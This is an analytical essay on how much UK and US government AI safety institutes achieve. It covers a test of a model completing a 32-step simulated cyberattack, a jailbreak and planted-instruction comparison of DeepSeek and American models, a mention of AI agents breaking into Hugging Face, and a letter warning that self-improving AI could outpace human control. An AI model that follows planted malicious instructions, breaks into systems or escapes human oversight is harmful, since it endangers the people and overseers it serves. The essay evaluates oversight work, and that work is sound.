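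### Two published evaluations

UK AISI's best-known test is its evaluation of the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic announced in April 2026. It was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Without UK AISI, the public would have had to rely mainly on what Anthropic and its chosen partners said about Mythos. Some scepticism was reasonable, because calling a product too dangerous to release also advertises it. The institute had no commercial interest in the model, and security experts cited its findings widely. The test also gave officials a specific result to plan around, which was that a model could now carry out a long attack from beginning to end without help, at least on a practice network.

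A decision that the test changed is harder to find. Germany set up its institute in June after its government failed to get access to Mythos. The British results may have shown German officials what a government with access could learn, but the flaws Anthropic had reported in widely used software were reason enough to act.

The result was also soon out of date. By May, The Indian Express was reporting that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI could complete the attack much faster than a human. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. Ten attempts per model are too few to rank Kimi K3 and Mythos by how often they complete the attack. If both models had a true success rate of 20%, their success counts would still differ by two or more in about 40% of such comparisons. The average number of steps completed is more informative because every attempt counts towards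 it.

The US center's most detailed public evaluation of Chinese models covered DeepSeek and appeared in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, covering general ability, cost, security and censorship. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted for them to find. The widest performance gaps were in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

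Businesses could use these figures when choosing a supplier, but the main warning was not new. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1 model, and it refused none of them. Australia banned DeepSeek from official devices in February 2025, seven months before the evaluation, largely out of concern about where users' data would go. The center's contribution was to measure how easily attackers could hijack agents and to run the American models through the same tests.

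Readers also had reason to check the comparison, because Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented it as proof of American dominance. They could repeat the tests, since DeepSeek's models are free to download.

### The letter of November 2026

UK AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (29 November 2026). Burnham's response is the clearest case of a prime minister publicly acting on an institute's advice.

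The letter's main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Developers were already using their models to build the next ones, and the institute thought the prospect of doing this without people had come "a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The directors concluded that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but said they remained "highly uncertain". UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a Politico report, adds that clear signs of self-improvement might appear only once the process had begun.

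The institute's measurements supported part of this argument. The institute had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and later models were improving faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Doubling every eight months means growth of about 2.8 times a year, and doubling every five months means more than 5 times. This is evidence of fast progress in one field, but it does not show that AI systems are close to improving themselves without people. That claim is a forecast, and it is the part of the argument the directors were least sure of.

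On Monday 30 November, Burnham read out the institute's conclusion to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. The government published the letter the same day. 10 Downing Street then announced a cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair himself, and four "guardrails" that he wants other countries to agree to:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
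- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The cabinet committee is the most definite of these changes. Such committees settle policy that several departments share, and one chaired by the prime minister can overrule a reluctant minister. The guardrails are goals for the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027 and do not yet bind developers. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He did not promise the institute a legal right to test models, although less than two weeks earlier the trade committee had listed the absence of that right among ten gaps in British policy.

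Other events pushed him in the same direction. The week before, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said the evidence suggested AI tools had helped the attackers. He had also spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, on 28 November, the day before the letter's date. Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI published their own calls for limits on AI development on the day Burnham addressed MPs.

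Parliament had been asking for action since the summer. On 4 September, the chair of the science committee asked in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The trade committee was already collecting evidence on a global AI safety convention under Britain's G20 presidency, so the idea of using the G20 was being discussed before the directors wrote.

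Commentators largely agreed on the causes. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI had seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for Burnham when he took office in July. It also quotes Tom Ough of UnHerd, who credited both the cyberattack and the letter with changing Burnham's mind.

The letter probably influenced what Burnham said more than whether he acted. The attack on a government department would have forced some response, and it explains why he ordered the investigation and the review of departments' cyber defences, but not why he spent so much of his evidence on AI systems that build themselves. The company leaders had raised that danger too, but he could not easily have relied on them. Anthropic had sold shares to the public two weeks earlier, and David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council,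 had dismissed Amodei's proposals as an attempt to burden smaller competitors. Burnham could cite his own civil servants without raising the same suspicion of commercial motives.

He may also have wanted the letter for this purpose. It is dated the day before a planned appearance in Parliament, and he asked the institute to publish it. If he had already decided to speak about AI, the letter helped him justify that decision but did not cause it.

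Some events that followed the letter would have happened anyway. On 4 December, King Charles and representatives of several AI companies launched ten principles that include keeping humans in control. The principles came out of the September meeting of AI leaders in Scotland, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. The £500 million for AI testing and cyber defences that Downing Street mentioned was already in the Budget.

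The US center has nothing comparable. Its best chance to influence a major decision came in June 2026, when the government's export order took two of Anthropic's models offline for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The government apparently gave little weight to the center's tests. Since then, the halt in the center's publications has made any influence harder to see. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* contrasts Burnham's warning with Trump's view that AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president. A letter like the British one would have been less welcome in Washington.

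### Inspect and other borrowed methods

UK AISI released Inspect, its free evaluation software, in May 2024. Inspect handles the parts common to most evaluations, so testers can concentrate on writing good tasks. It gives a model the tasks, lets the model use tools inside a sealed-off computer, scores the answers and logs each run in full.

METR, an American nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, switched from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to Inspect for the version of its measurements published in January 2026. Its adoption is the most telling among the institutes and independent evaluators that use Inspect, because an organisation with a working tool has little reason to switch unless the new one is better or makes it easier to work with others.

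Testers would have managed without Inspect. OpenAI had published an evaluation framework in 2023, and the nonprofit EleutherAI had an older one that many researchers used. But these tools were designed mainly for question-and-answer tests, and testing agents takes much more software. Without Inspect, several organisations would probably have built that software separately, at greater total cost and with results that were harder to compare. In the first joint test by the International Network, small differences in software changed a mathematics score by more than six points. A shared tool can prevent some of these discrepancies, though a fault in it would affect all its users at once.

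The number of users is an incomplete measure here too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the standard for private testing firms and make it cheaper to start one. Whether that makes AI safer depends on which tests these firms run with it and whether anyone acts on the results.

The US center has influenced methods mainly through written guidance, and the International Network based its first guidance on a NIST document. This shows that testers in other governments found the document useful, but not that they test differently because of it.

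Other governments have also copied the idea of an institute. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney told the New York Times that UK AISI had become a template. She helped organise a visit to Australia in 2025 by Jade Leung, then UK AISI's chief technology officer, and Australia opened its own institute the next year. Australia had already joined the agreement on a network of institutes in Seoul in 2024, so it would probably have set one up eventually, but the visit may have affected the institute's timing and design.

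### Why counts mislead

The counts of 40 evaluations by the US center and dozens of vulnerabilities found by UK AISI measure activity. An evaluation can be an afternoon of standard questions or a month of work by specialists, and both count as one. The count also rises when developers release more models, even if the institute's work on them isn't useful. An institute could raise its count by running more shallow tests, but it would then have less time for the difficult ones that find new problems.

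Counts of flaws are also hard to interpret because they can rise for opposite reasons. If a red team finds 15 flaws one year and 30 the next, the team may have become better at its job, or the developers may have become worse at theirs. A drop to five could mean that the team had succeeded, because developers had learned from its earlier reports.

Secrecy hides both successes and failures. If a classified test led the intelligence agencies to stop a planned attack, the public would not hear of it, and the institute's published record would understate its value. The public would probably not hear of a company ignoring a private warning either, and in that case the record would overstate the institute's value. Outsiders cannot tell which is more common.

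Reliance on cooperative companies biases the published record towards success. Suppose an institute reports 20 flaws to a developer, which fixes 12 and describes ten of those fixes in its system card. A reader of the card would see ten flaws, all fixed, and would not learn that eight others were left open. Companies that refuse access do not appear in the record, though their models may be the ones that most need testing. The published cases therefore show what institutes can achieve with willing partners, but are a poor guide to what would happen with a developer that had something to hide.

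An auditor with access to the confidential reports could correct for much of this. The auditor could take a random sample of the flaws UK AISI has reported, including confidential ones, and check whether the developer already knew about each flaw, when the developer fixed it, and whether the fix still holds against a new attack. The National Audit Office could do this, though it is not known to have examined the institute so far. The trade committee's inquiry relied on witnesses and written evidence, so its praise for UK AISI reflects the institute's reputation among informed people. That reputation is some evidence of the institute's value, but many of those people know its work only through what it has chosen to publish.
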